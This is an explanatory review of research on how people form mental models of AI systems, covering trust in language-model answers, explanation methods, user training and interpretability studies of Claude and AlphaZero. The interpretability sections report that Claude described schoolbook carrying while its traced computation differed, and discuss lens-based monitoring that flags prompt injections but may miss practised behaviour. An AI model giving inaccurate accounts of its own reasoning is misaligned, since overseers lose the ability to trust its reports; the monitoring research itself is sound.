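People who don't yet know whether a language model's answer is correct can judge it by its wording. The model can compute a probability that its answer is right, but the text does not normally include it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this probability with readers' estimates. Participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

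The language models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the participants' estimates did. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time, and the participants' estimates only 59 to 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations did not convey it. Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were uncertain, so people may overestimate by less in ordinary use.

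In a second set of experiments, the researchers instructed the language models to open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose as the wording became more certain. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Users who take detail as a sign of knowledge are relying on something that has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

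The obvious remedy is to match an answer's wording to the probability the model computed for it. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses where the two already matched. Participants then estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the system. When they changed its answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the system's original answers to the same questions were right 39 per cent of the time. Knowing when to doubt the system could still help someone who can look the answer up or ask a colleague, which participants could not do in the experiment.

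Human-like presentation also encourages people to assume that problems which are hard for humans are hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 people and two sets of mathematics problems. The AI was right 66 per cent of the time on both sets, while people were right 78 per cent of the time on the easy set and 23 per cent on the hard set. It was therefore best to use people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI, learning each time whether their choice had succeeded, and then decided which to use for ten more problems of each type.

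| Final decision | AI with human-like presentation | AI presented as a "black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| People for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 55% | 73% |

The human-like version had a name, its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the instructions described its behaviour in the active voice. Since these features came together, the experiment can't show which mattered. The mistake also had only a modest effect. Using AI for all 20 problems would give 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best division of the problems.

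Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI* that, according to critics, human-like descriptions of AI set misleading expectations. The experiment supports that criticism in one respect, suggesting that human-like presentation can make it harder to learn where a system is weak, even from dozens of results.

### When learned limits go out of date

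Dell'Acqua and colleagues found limits in GPT-4 as it was in 2023. A peer-reviewed version, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Organization Science* about three years after GPT-4's release, but its results still describe the 2023 model rather than the systems available in 2026. A consultant who still keeps all work with spreadsheets and interviews away from AI because of that experiment may be avoiding a weakness that no longer exists. Similarly, the mathematics problems that ChatGPT 3.5 failed are a poor guide to what its successors can do.

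The theory paper *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* gives rapid change in the systems as one reason why the limits of their abilities keep moving. Even a careful observer's estimate will be out of date if she doesn't know that the system has changed. Suppose a user has seen a system get 20 of 40 answers right, and an update then raises its accuracy to 90 per cent. If it gets 36 of the next 40 right, she will have seen 56 correct answers out of 80, and if she weights them all equally, she will estimate its accuracy at 70 per cent. Someone who revises her beliefs at half the proper rate will underestimate it even more.

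She would catch up faster by discarding the first 40 results, but she would have to know when the update happened. She would also lose useful evidence if most of the old weaknesses remain. And because an update can introduce errors on questions the model used to answer correctly, she can't assume that the new version does everything the old one did.

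## Do explanations and training give users a more accurate model?

People who have to work out a system's limits from its answers often learn slowly, so designers try to supply that knowledge directly. They can show how the system reached an answer, describe where it tends to fail, or train people before they start. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with systems that predict a category or a number.

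### What the main aids show

In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) distinguish global methods, which show a system's overall logic, from local ones, which explain a single output. The table gives invented examples of what a user might see when a system predicts that a shop manager earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Aid | What the user might see | What she could learn |
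|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Long working hours raised the prediction, and having no degree lowered it | Process, for this case |
| Rule | Married people who work over 45 hours a week nearly always get this prediction | Process, for cases that fit the rule |
| Example | A similar person for whom the system made the same prediction | Process, by comparison |
| Counterfactual | With a 35-hour week, the prediction would have changed | Process, near this case |
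| Simple model | The whole formula | Process, for every case |
| Confidence score | 72 per cent | Error boundary, for this case |
| Behaviour description | The system is right about only 55 per cent of self-employed people | Error boundary, for a group |
| Training | A lesson, or practice cases with the right answers | Either, depending on the content |

LIME, a common method for estimating feature importance, works on any classifier. It makes many altered copies of a case, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction, but only for cases close to the original. Another method, Anchor, searches for a rule whose matching cases nearly always get the same prediction.

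A prototype model gives examples as part of its normal working. It converts each case into a list of numbers, *z*, and compares it with stored cases, *p*:

similarity = e^(−‖*z* − *p*‖²)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them, ‖*z* − *p*‖, grows. The system predicts the category of the most similar stored case and can show that case to the user. The user then knows which case determined the prediction, but may not see why the system treats the two cases as similar.

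### Can people predict what the system will do?

Someone who says she understands a system may be mistaken, so a simulatability test asks her to predict its output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two forms of the test with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. (This is Mohit Bansal. Gagan Bansal led the Marvin experiment.)

In the forward test, the user predicts the system's output for new cases:

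1. She studies 16 cases, each with the right answer and the system's prediction.
2. She predicts the system's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back.
3. She studies the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. She predicts the output for the same new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, she predicts how a change to a case will affect the output:

1. She sees a case, the right answer, the system's prediction and an altered version of the case.
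2. She predicts the system's output for the altered version.
3. She sees the same material with an explanation of the original prediction.
4. She predicts the output for the altered version again.

In both tests, the change in her accuracy between the second step and the fourth is the estimated effect of the explanations.

An explanation can reveal the output it explains, as LIME does by displaying the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore never asked people to predict an output whose explanation they had seen. People can also predict a system's output just by knowing the right answer. One of the systems predicted incomes and was right 83 per cent of the time, so someone who knew everyone's income but nothing about the system could have predicted 83 per cent of its outputs. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the system was wrong on half of them, which made this strategy no better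 than chance.

Participants predicted the outputs of systems that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as above or below $50,000. Before they saw explanations, they predicted correctly 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on incomes. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed, grouped first by type of data and then by type of test.

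| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Path to a different prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to reach significance by chance even if no explanation worked. Participants also looked at the same material twice, so practice may account for part of any gain. But the margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so the experiment may have missed real gains from some of these methods.

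An explanation can be correct and still not help users predict what a system will do. In one example, the system classified a review praising a "bittersweet" film that was "rich with human events" as positive. It classified an altered version as negative, in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words were changed. Anchor's explanation of the original result was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive classification. That rule no longer applied once the word was gone, so users could not tell what the system would do. LIME gave tiny weights to all three changed words, which suggested that the prediction would stay the same. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after users saw explanations.

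Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system gave its answer. LIME and the combined explanations scored highest, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the system's answers better after explanations they rated more highly. For film reviews, raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Designers who ask users whether an explanation helped may therefore learn little about whether it improved users' predictions.

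### When seeing the formula makes mistakes harder to notice

Even when people can predict a system's output, they may not make better decisions with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. The system used a simple formula that included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its result. One version of the formula used two facts about the apartment and another used eight, but everyone saw all eight facts. The two versions predicted the same price for nearly all the apartments.

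In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices. For each of the next twelve, they guessed what the system would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Participants who saw the system's formula, which used two facts about each apartment, were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions any more closely than people who used an eight-fact system without seeing its formula. Following them more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the system's predictions were more accurate than participants' final estimates.

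The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula did not include the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was far too high. Participants who saw the formula stayed closer to this price than those who didn't. The second experiment repeated the first with prices scaled down to match the rest of the United States and had the same result, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the reason.

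Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who were busy reading the formula overlooked the apartment's strange layout. In a further experiment, they told half of the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Although this message didn't explain the system, it helped people correct it. Among participants who saw the message, the formula no longer made a significant difference. People who could see in the formula that each bathroom added $350,000 still needed a reminder to use what they knew about homes.

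A false belief about the system may have helped some people in the first two experiments. Those who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that it allowed for the odd layout, so they guessed that the system would predict a lower price than it did. Their low guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate, and may have pulled that estimate down towards a sensible figure. This can't be the whole explanation, because showing people the formula still did harm in the later experiment, where nobody guessed the system's prediction. But it shows how someone with a less accurate process model could make a better decision.

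The formula helped the researchers design the test, because they could see from it that extra bathrooms would produce absurd prices. They had time to study it and were looking for weaknesses, whereas participants had to price an apartment. It may therefore make sense to show a formula to people who test a system, and to users only if they ask.

### Teaching people how a recommender works

People can learn how a system works when somebody teaches them. In *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), 62 people, only one of whom had studied computer science, used an internet radio service that chose songs for them. They could steer it by rating songs or telling it to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. Half had another 15 minutes on how the service worked, including how it judged whether two artists were similar and what it could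 measure in a recording.

Participants then answered six questions about which action would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. Each right answer scored +1 and each wrong answer −1, multiplied by the participant's confidence from 1 to 4, so totals could range from −24 to +24. The group with the extra lesson scored higher on the first day (p = 0.004) and five days later (p < 0.001).

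Neither group's average changed significantly over those five days, although everyone used the service at home and had plenty of chances to see how it responded to their instructions. On average, participants learned little about how it worked from using it, and more from a short lesson.

The people whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to be satisfied with the music they got. A radio service exists mainly to satisfy its listeners, so this is some evidence that understanding helps. But the causation may run the other way, because people who happened to get good results from their adjustments would have been happier and would also have learned from them.

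That lesson came from a human tutor, but most users get only what is on the screen. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up by the same group, separates two properties of an explanation. Soundness is how truthful each part of it is, and completeness is how much of the system it covers. An explanation loses soundness when it describes a complicated system with a simpler rule, and it loses completeness when it describes only some of the steps.

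The music recommender first found listeners with similar taste, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by the artists those listeners played most. Each tree was a series of tests on features such as tempo and energy. Each of the 17 participants received one of four sets of explanations on paper. The soundest set showed a sample of the real trees, while the least sound set replaced them with a single test on one feature. The most complete set added an overview of the whole process and the system's certainty about each song.

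In Kulesza and colleagues' study, people who got the fullest and soundest explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding, and were the only ones who correctly described how the system chose songs. The researchers had expected middling explanations to work best, because full ones might overwhelm people, but most people who got the middling ones scored near the bottom. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness, although people who got the least sound explanations found them more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. With only four or five people in each group, a few unusually able participants could have produced this pattern.

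More detail helped the music listeners but harmed the people who priced apartments, probably because the two groups had different tasks. A researcher asked the listeners after each song why the system had chosen it, so studying the explanation was their task. The people pricing apartments had to work out a price while dividing their attention between the formula and the apartment. A full explanation may therefore suit people better during training than while they are making a decision.

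### Telling people where the system fails

A designer can also tell people when the system is likely to be wrong, without explaining its reasoning. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people who spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. A third worked alone, a third saw a simulated system's predictions, and a third saw the predictions plus a description whenever a case belonged to a group on which the system did badly. The description might give the system's accuracy on reviews with more than three exclamation marks, or warn that it often confused two kinds of woodpecker.

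Each participant had 30 cases. The system was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only 2 of 5 in one group of cases where it was weak and 1 of 5 in the other. Participants were told that the system was 90 per cent accurate, but it was right on 73 per cent of these cases.

| Task | Gain over people working alone, with predictions and descriptions | Did the pair beat both members? |
|---|---|---|
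| Hotel reviews | About 14 points (95% interval 6 to 22) | No |
| Satellite images | Not significant | No |
| Birds | About 8 points (95% interval 0 to 16) | Yes |

The descriptions worked best for one pair of woodpeckers. People who saw only the system's predictions did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the description did not do worse. The 90 per cent score for birds in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues appears to come from this group. If so, the people who achieved that score didn't have to discover which birds the system confused, because the researchers told them.

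On the hotel reviews, participants made poor use of the descriptions. Each review had only two possible answers, so where the system was right 20 per cent of the time, the opposite answer was right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who accepted the system's answer on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the other ten would have got 19 of the 20 and 7 of the ten right, or 87 per cent overall. Participants scored about 70 per cent, and the descriptions did not significantly improve their accuracy on the groups of reviews where the system was weak. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the system was probably wrong but not whether to override it. The description could have recommended the opposite answer.

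People given descriptions did not score significantly higher overall in any of the three tasks than people who saw only the predictions. Each group had about 25 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The descriptions also had no significant effect on how helpful or trustworthy people found the system.

Someone has to find the groups of cases where a system performs poorly before anyone can describe them to users. Cabrera and colleagues discuss a method by Mozannar and colleagues that finds regions of similar cases around a system's failures and teaches people with examples from them. This method could expose weaknesses that the developers had missed, but users have to work out for themselves what the examples have in common. After an update, developers can repeat either kind of analysis and warn users that the old weaknesses have changed.

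In He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction of Thoughts*, users helped to write the list of weaknesses themselves. The study had 40 students label pictures that the researchers had distorted, for instance by blurring them or reducing them to outlines. It had three phases, at least a day apart:

1. Students labelled 120 pictures alone, saw the right answers, and noted which distortions they found hard.
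2. They labelled 180 pictures with an AI system. After every 30, they listed the distortions that they thought a person should handle, and a warning then appeared on pictures that matched.
3. They did the same with another 180 pictures, but the system proposed distortions too, based on its record in the first phase, and the two lists were merged.

Pairs were more accurate with the merged list than with the student's own list (p < 0.05). Pairs using the merged list also spent nearly 25 per cent less time on each picture than when students saw the system's labels without any list, and over 30 per cent less than students working alone. The merged lists were closer to the best possible division of the work. Students rated their confidence at 4.97 out of 7 for the merged list and 4.33 for their own.

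Every student did the phases in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though He and colleagues report that a pilot study found no notable learning effect. The warnings also make it hard to tell how much students had learned, because a student who forgot the list could still do well by doubting the system whenever a warning appeared. The descriptions for reviews and birds raise the same problem, since they appeared beside the cases they applied to. Neither study tested people after removing these prompts. This may not matter to a deployer who can keep the prompts on screen, but it means the human-AI pair can improve without a lasting change in the person's mental model.

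### Why explanations fail

Reading an explanation takes time, and users may decide it isn't worth it. Kulesza and colleagues cite research by Bunt and colleagues in which people who couldn't change how a system reasoned had very little interest in any explanation of it. Hong and colleagues describe another experiment in which more complex explanations slowed people down and satisfied them less, without necessarily making them less accurate.

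An explanation can also produce an illusion of understanding, in which people think they understand more than they do. In a study by Cramer and colleagues, people who saw why a system considered two items similar felt that they understood how it worked, but nobody measured whether they did. Technical training does not reliably prevent the illusion. Hong and colleagues report that data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. People who think they already understand a system have little reason to look for more information, and contrary evidence may not correct them. When Tullio and colleagues studied a system that predicted whether office workers were available, users often fitted its surprising predictions into their existing beliefs.

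Some explanations are themselves misleading. LIME's weighted sum approximates the system only near one case, so a user who applies it to a very different case may predict the wrong output. If a simplified rule leaves out the feature that caused an error, the user may conclude that the system handled the case well.

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's advice, whether or not the advice was right. Cabrera and colleagues cite several studies with this result, and note that a person and a system together can do worse than either alone. These findings fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps with a decision only if it lets the user verify the answer.

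Learning the right answers afterwards may protect people from being misled, because they can see when a convincing explanation came with a wrong answer. This could explain the tentative pattern in the review by Berger and colleagues, in which human-AI pairs given explanations did better in studies with feedback.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing is a way to reduce this kind of automatic acceptance. It requires people to think about a case before they can accept the system's answer, for example by making them wait or give their own answer first.

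One of the apartment experiments used such a procedure, although its purpose was to measure how far people moved towards the system's advice. Participants priced all twelve apartments before learning that there was a system, then saw its predictions next to their own and could revise their prices. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the system's mistakes than those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that pricing an apartment first made people notice its layout. However, they did not randomly assign whether people priced the apartments first, so this explanation relies on a comparison with their other experiments, which also differed in the amount of practice.

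The procedure has costs. The person has to do every case herself, which removes much of the time the system might have saved. Her first answer can also hold her back when the system is right. The researchers measured this by the weight of advice:

weight = |final answer − first answer| / |system's answer − first answer|

Suppose a user first prices an apartment at $800,000, the system predicts $1.2 million, and she settles on $1 million. The weight she gives the prediction is 200,000/400,000, or 0.5. If the system is right, her final estimate is $200,000 too low because she held on to part of her own answer. If the true price is $800,000, her final estimate is $200,000 too high because she moved halfway to the system's. Forcing people to answer before they see the prediction therefore suits work where the person is often right when the system is wrong.

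The benefit of answering before seeing the system's prediction may fade with use. In a pilot, participants priced each apartment, saw the system's prediction and then revised their price. Some could see the system's formula, which used two facts about each apartment. Their first answers moved closer to the system's predictions over time, probably because they had learned the formula and were applying it themselves. An answer reached this way is no longer an independent check on the system, even though the person gives it before seeing the prediction.

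### Preparing people to use language models

Users of a language model need to know what they can ask for as well as when to reject the answer. *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* (Hoefer, 2025) describes how 18 people used TellTime, a calendar that uses a language model to turn a spoken account of the day into separate entries. TellTime could generally handle long stories with corrections and events out of order, but some participants gave it one short statement at a time, such as "9 am ate breakfast". One had learned from the voice assistant Siri to hurry, and another had concluded from Zoom's automatic transcripts that she had to "speak like a computer".

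These participants underestimated the system, and the computer science students among them were the most cautious. People with less technical experience talked to it more freely and were more willing to experiment. Knowledge of older systems can therefore give people a worse model of a new one. The mistake did little harm here because short statements also produced a correct calendar, but these users lost much of the convenience of speaking.

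Some participants changed their approach after more practice. A few tested the system's limits with odd commands, such as moving every event by an hour, but most did not experiment. Hoefer proposes giving people a safe place to practise, where they can run and then alter a complicated story that is already loaded. He also suggests a video of someone telling such a story and getting the right entries. The study did not test either idea, and it reports what participants said and did, not how accurately they could predict the system.

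A video of the calendar handling a longer request could correct the belief that it understands only short phrases, but it could also lead people to expect too much. People who see a language model do something difficult tend to expect it to manage easier things, and sometimes it can't. Practice material would therefore need to include requests that the system got wrong in tests of the version people are about to use.

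## What can users learn from a model's internal workings?

Methods such as LIME work only from a system's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also study the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. This might give users process knowledge that they can't get from a system's answers, but the work on language models is at an early stage. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, which summarizes its 2025 research for general readers, Anthropic wrote that even the developers don't understand how these models do most of what they do.

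### How researchers read a neural network

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers that each do arithmetic on them. Each activation belongs to a unit called a neuron. Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron typically contributes to many unrelated functions. This overlap probably arises because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

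Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, worked around this problem in a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. In place of neurons it has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often matches something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it. They then trace how the language model arrived at an output:

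1. They run a prompt through the readable network and record which features are active.
2. They calculate how strongly each feature affected the others and the output, and draw the result as an attribution graph.
3. They remove the features that made little difference and group the rest by meaning.
4. They go back to the original language model, suppress or replace a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

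The last step is essential because the graph describes the imitation, which may work differently from the original. For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the whole answer, or first worked out that the state was Texas. The graph contained both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude was therefore using the intermediate step, although the shortcut existed too.

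Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. They also note that the readable network doesn't reproduce the original exactly and doesn't explain attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. The procedure also guarantees some agreement between the graph and the interventions, so they give most weight to changes in the final output.

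### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

When the researchers gave Claude the sum 36 + 59, they found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, and in it features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit, and in it a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results favoured 95.

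Neither calculation is enough alone, but together they determine the sum. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum picks out the right one. The estimate of 92 was off by 3, which is close enough to identify 95.

The last-digit feature was also active in a citation, where nobody had asked for a sum. Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 dates from 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

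Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But the graph for this longer exchange contained the same features and the same two paths as before. They explain the mismatch by saying that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that nobody designed and that left no description behind.

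### What a user would wrongly predict

A bookkeeper who believes Claude's description would expect mistakes in sums that involve carrying, so she would check 36 + 59 and skip 42 + 35. But the paths the researchers traced have no carrying step. If Claude added 42 and 35 the same way and estimated the total at 71, it would answer 67, the nearest number ending in 7, and she would miss the error.

She would also be wrong about how errors spread. Suppose a fault made the last digit 3 instead of 5, as if Claude had added 1 and 2. With the schoolbook method, there would be nothing to carry, so the answer would be 83. With two parallel paths, the estimate would still be near 92, so the answer would be 93.

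Experience with the system might not correct her misunderstanding. If its estimate for 36 + 59 were 89, it would answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5. A child who forgets to carry gets the same answer, so she would take the mistake as proof that she understood the system.

These predictions assume a simplified mechanism, in which Claude picks the nearest number with the right last digit. Only a count of its actual errors could confirm them. Her false process model does her no harm as long as Claude's sums are right. If she suspects that they are wrong, a calculator will help her more than a correct account of the features.

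### Reading the words a language model could say

An attribution graph takes skill to interpret and covers only one prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method that takes less work, the Jacobian lens. It lists words that a language model is in a position to say, whether or not it says them.

Let *h* be the list of activations at some layer and *h′* the list at the last layer. The researchers measured how a small change in *h* alters *h′*, both at the current word and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

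*J* = average of ∂*h′*/∂*h*

To read the activations for a new prompt, they multiply them by *J*, rescale the result, and apply *W*, the table that the language model itself uses to turn its last list into a score for every word it knows:

scores = *W* × norm(*J* × *h*)

The readout consists of the words with the highest scores. Averaging across prompts matters because the effect on any one prompt reflects both how readily the language model could talk about a concept and what it is using the concept for at that moment.

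Most of the tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the readout although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. To check that the concept affected the answer, the researchers swapped the part of the activations that represented "spider" with the part that represented "ant", and the answer changed to 6.

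On 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this one, a swap produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A harder test checked whether the same swap would change the answers to several different questions. Replacing France with China, for instance, should change the capital, the language and the continent. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Either the language model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens reads them from the wrong place.

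Readouts can show the order in which a model does the steps of a calculation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 ranked highest in the readouts at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. Someone who saw this would know that the model had worked through the steps in the usual order, but not how it had added 4 and 17.

### When a readout misleads

Gurnee and colleagues found that these lists sometimes include words for concepts the system isn't using and sometimes omit words for concepts it is using.

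In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read passages in a language that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the task was to name the language, give a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" inside the model changed the language it named, and changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so that task did not depend on the word "Spanish", even though the word appeared in the readout.

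In another experiment, Claude continued passages whose lines had a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters a line holds, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where Claude broke its lines.

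The researchers conclude that some work bypasses the representations that the lens can read. Anthropic lists fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts as examples. The lens can also identify only concepts that have a single entry in the system's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the system reads, appears as two separate words. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and some readouts make no sense to anyone. Other people can at least examine the method themselves, since readouts for open models are online and the article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one of these models.

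Other recent methods produce sentences instead of lists. One inserts an activation into a prompt and has the language model itself describe it. Another trains a separate system to answer questions about activations. A third, the natural-language autoencoder, turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods can express relationships that their lens misses. But they need much more computation, and they are more likely to confabulate, producing a description with no basis in the activations.

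The autoencoder has a built-in check, because text that leaves out too much won't allow an accurate reconstruction. But a good reconstruction doesn't prove that every sentence is true, since the text may contain invented details as well as the information needed to rebuild the activation. Fluent sentences are the most convenient of these outputs for users, and also the hardest to doubt. People already take longer explanations as a sign that an answer is right, and they may well treat a fluent description of an activation the same way.

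### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

People can also learn about the task itself from a model's internals. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players did not have.

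Researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. Many patterns would be useless to a person, so the researchers kept only those that passed two tests. A concept had to be teachable, meaning an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked it chose better moves after training on positions that illustrated it. It also had to be new, meaning it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted games between people.

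Four grandmasters then worked through puzzles based on the selected concepts. They first solved some on their own, then studied puzzles along with AlphaZero's preferred moves, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not put the concepts into words, so the players had to work out the idea behind the moves themselves.

All four players did better in the last phase than in the first, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. Each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles. If the phases were equally long, the largest gain was about five more puzzles out of 12, and the smallest was one more out of 16, which could easily be luck. The study had no comparison group, so practice with unusual positions may account for part of the improvement. The peer-reviewed paper *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues,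 2025) presents the study as evidence that such teaching is possible at the highest human level. The study supports that claim better than it supports any estimate of how much people typically gain.

It is also unclear how much the model's activations contributed to what the grandmasters learned. Grandmasters have long studied the moves of strong chess programs, and in this study they also learned from positions and moves. The activations were used to choose which positions they saw. Comparing them with a group that studied AlphaZero's moves in ordinary positions would show whether that choice made a difference.

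The players improved their task model, their understanding of what makes a good chess move. Since a solution counted as correct if it was the move AlphaZero preferred, they also got better at predicting the system, the skill a simulatability test measures. In chess, learning to predict AlphaZero is nearly the same as learning to play well, because AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person. If a system often made mistakes, someone taught to choose as it does would also learn its mistakes.

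### From a finding to a user

Who can use a finding about internals depends on what each person is able to see.

| Person | What they can usually see | What a finding could help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher with full access | Activations and features, which they can also alter | Test how the system reaches an output |
| Deployer | Activations if the language model is open, often only text if it is not | Flag risky cases, restrict uses, write guidance |
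| End user | The answer, and whatever the deployer displays | Decide whether to accept the answer |

Deployers may benefit before end users do. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest using it to flag transcripts for review. In their examples, the readouts showed that Sonnet 4.5 had detected a bug in some code and had identified suspicious search results as a prompt injection. A deployer could turn such a readout into a warning beside the answer, so that a programmer could learn something about where the answer might be wrong without knowing what an activation is. The deployer would first need to measure how often the warning appeared for sound code and how often it failed to appear for faulty code. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring these readouts is enough to catch harmful behaviour, partly because well-practised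 behaviour may bypass what the lens reads.

For a finding to improve an end user's own mental model, more has to go right:

1. Researchers confirm the mechanism in the system itself, on the kind of case she brings to it.
2. The version she uses still works that way.
3. Someone translates the mechanism into a statement about her work, such as which cases will go wrong or which facts the system ignores.
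4. She receives that statement when she can use it, and understands it.
5. She makes better decisions than she would have made without it.

The addition study completes part of the first step. It covers one language model from 2024, and its successors may not add in the same way. It also doesn't reach the third step, since the bookkeeper can't work out which sums to check from "one path estimates the size and another fixes the last digit". The AlphaZero study avoided much of this difficulty because grandmasters already think in terms of positions and moves.

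In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose agentic interpretability, in which the language model would converse with the user, estimate what she already knows, and adapt its explanation to her. They imagine a chess system that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, and sets her puzzles to match. They contrast this with inspective interpretability, which analyzes the system's internal workings and produces something fixed, such as a graph, that several people can examine and argue about.

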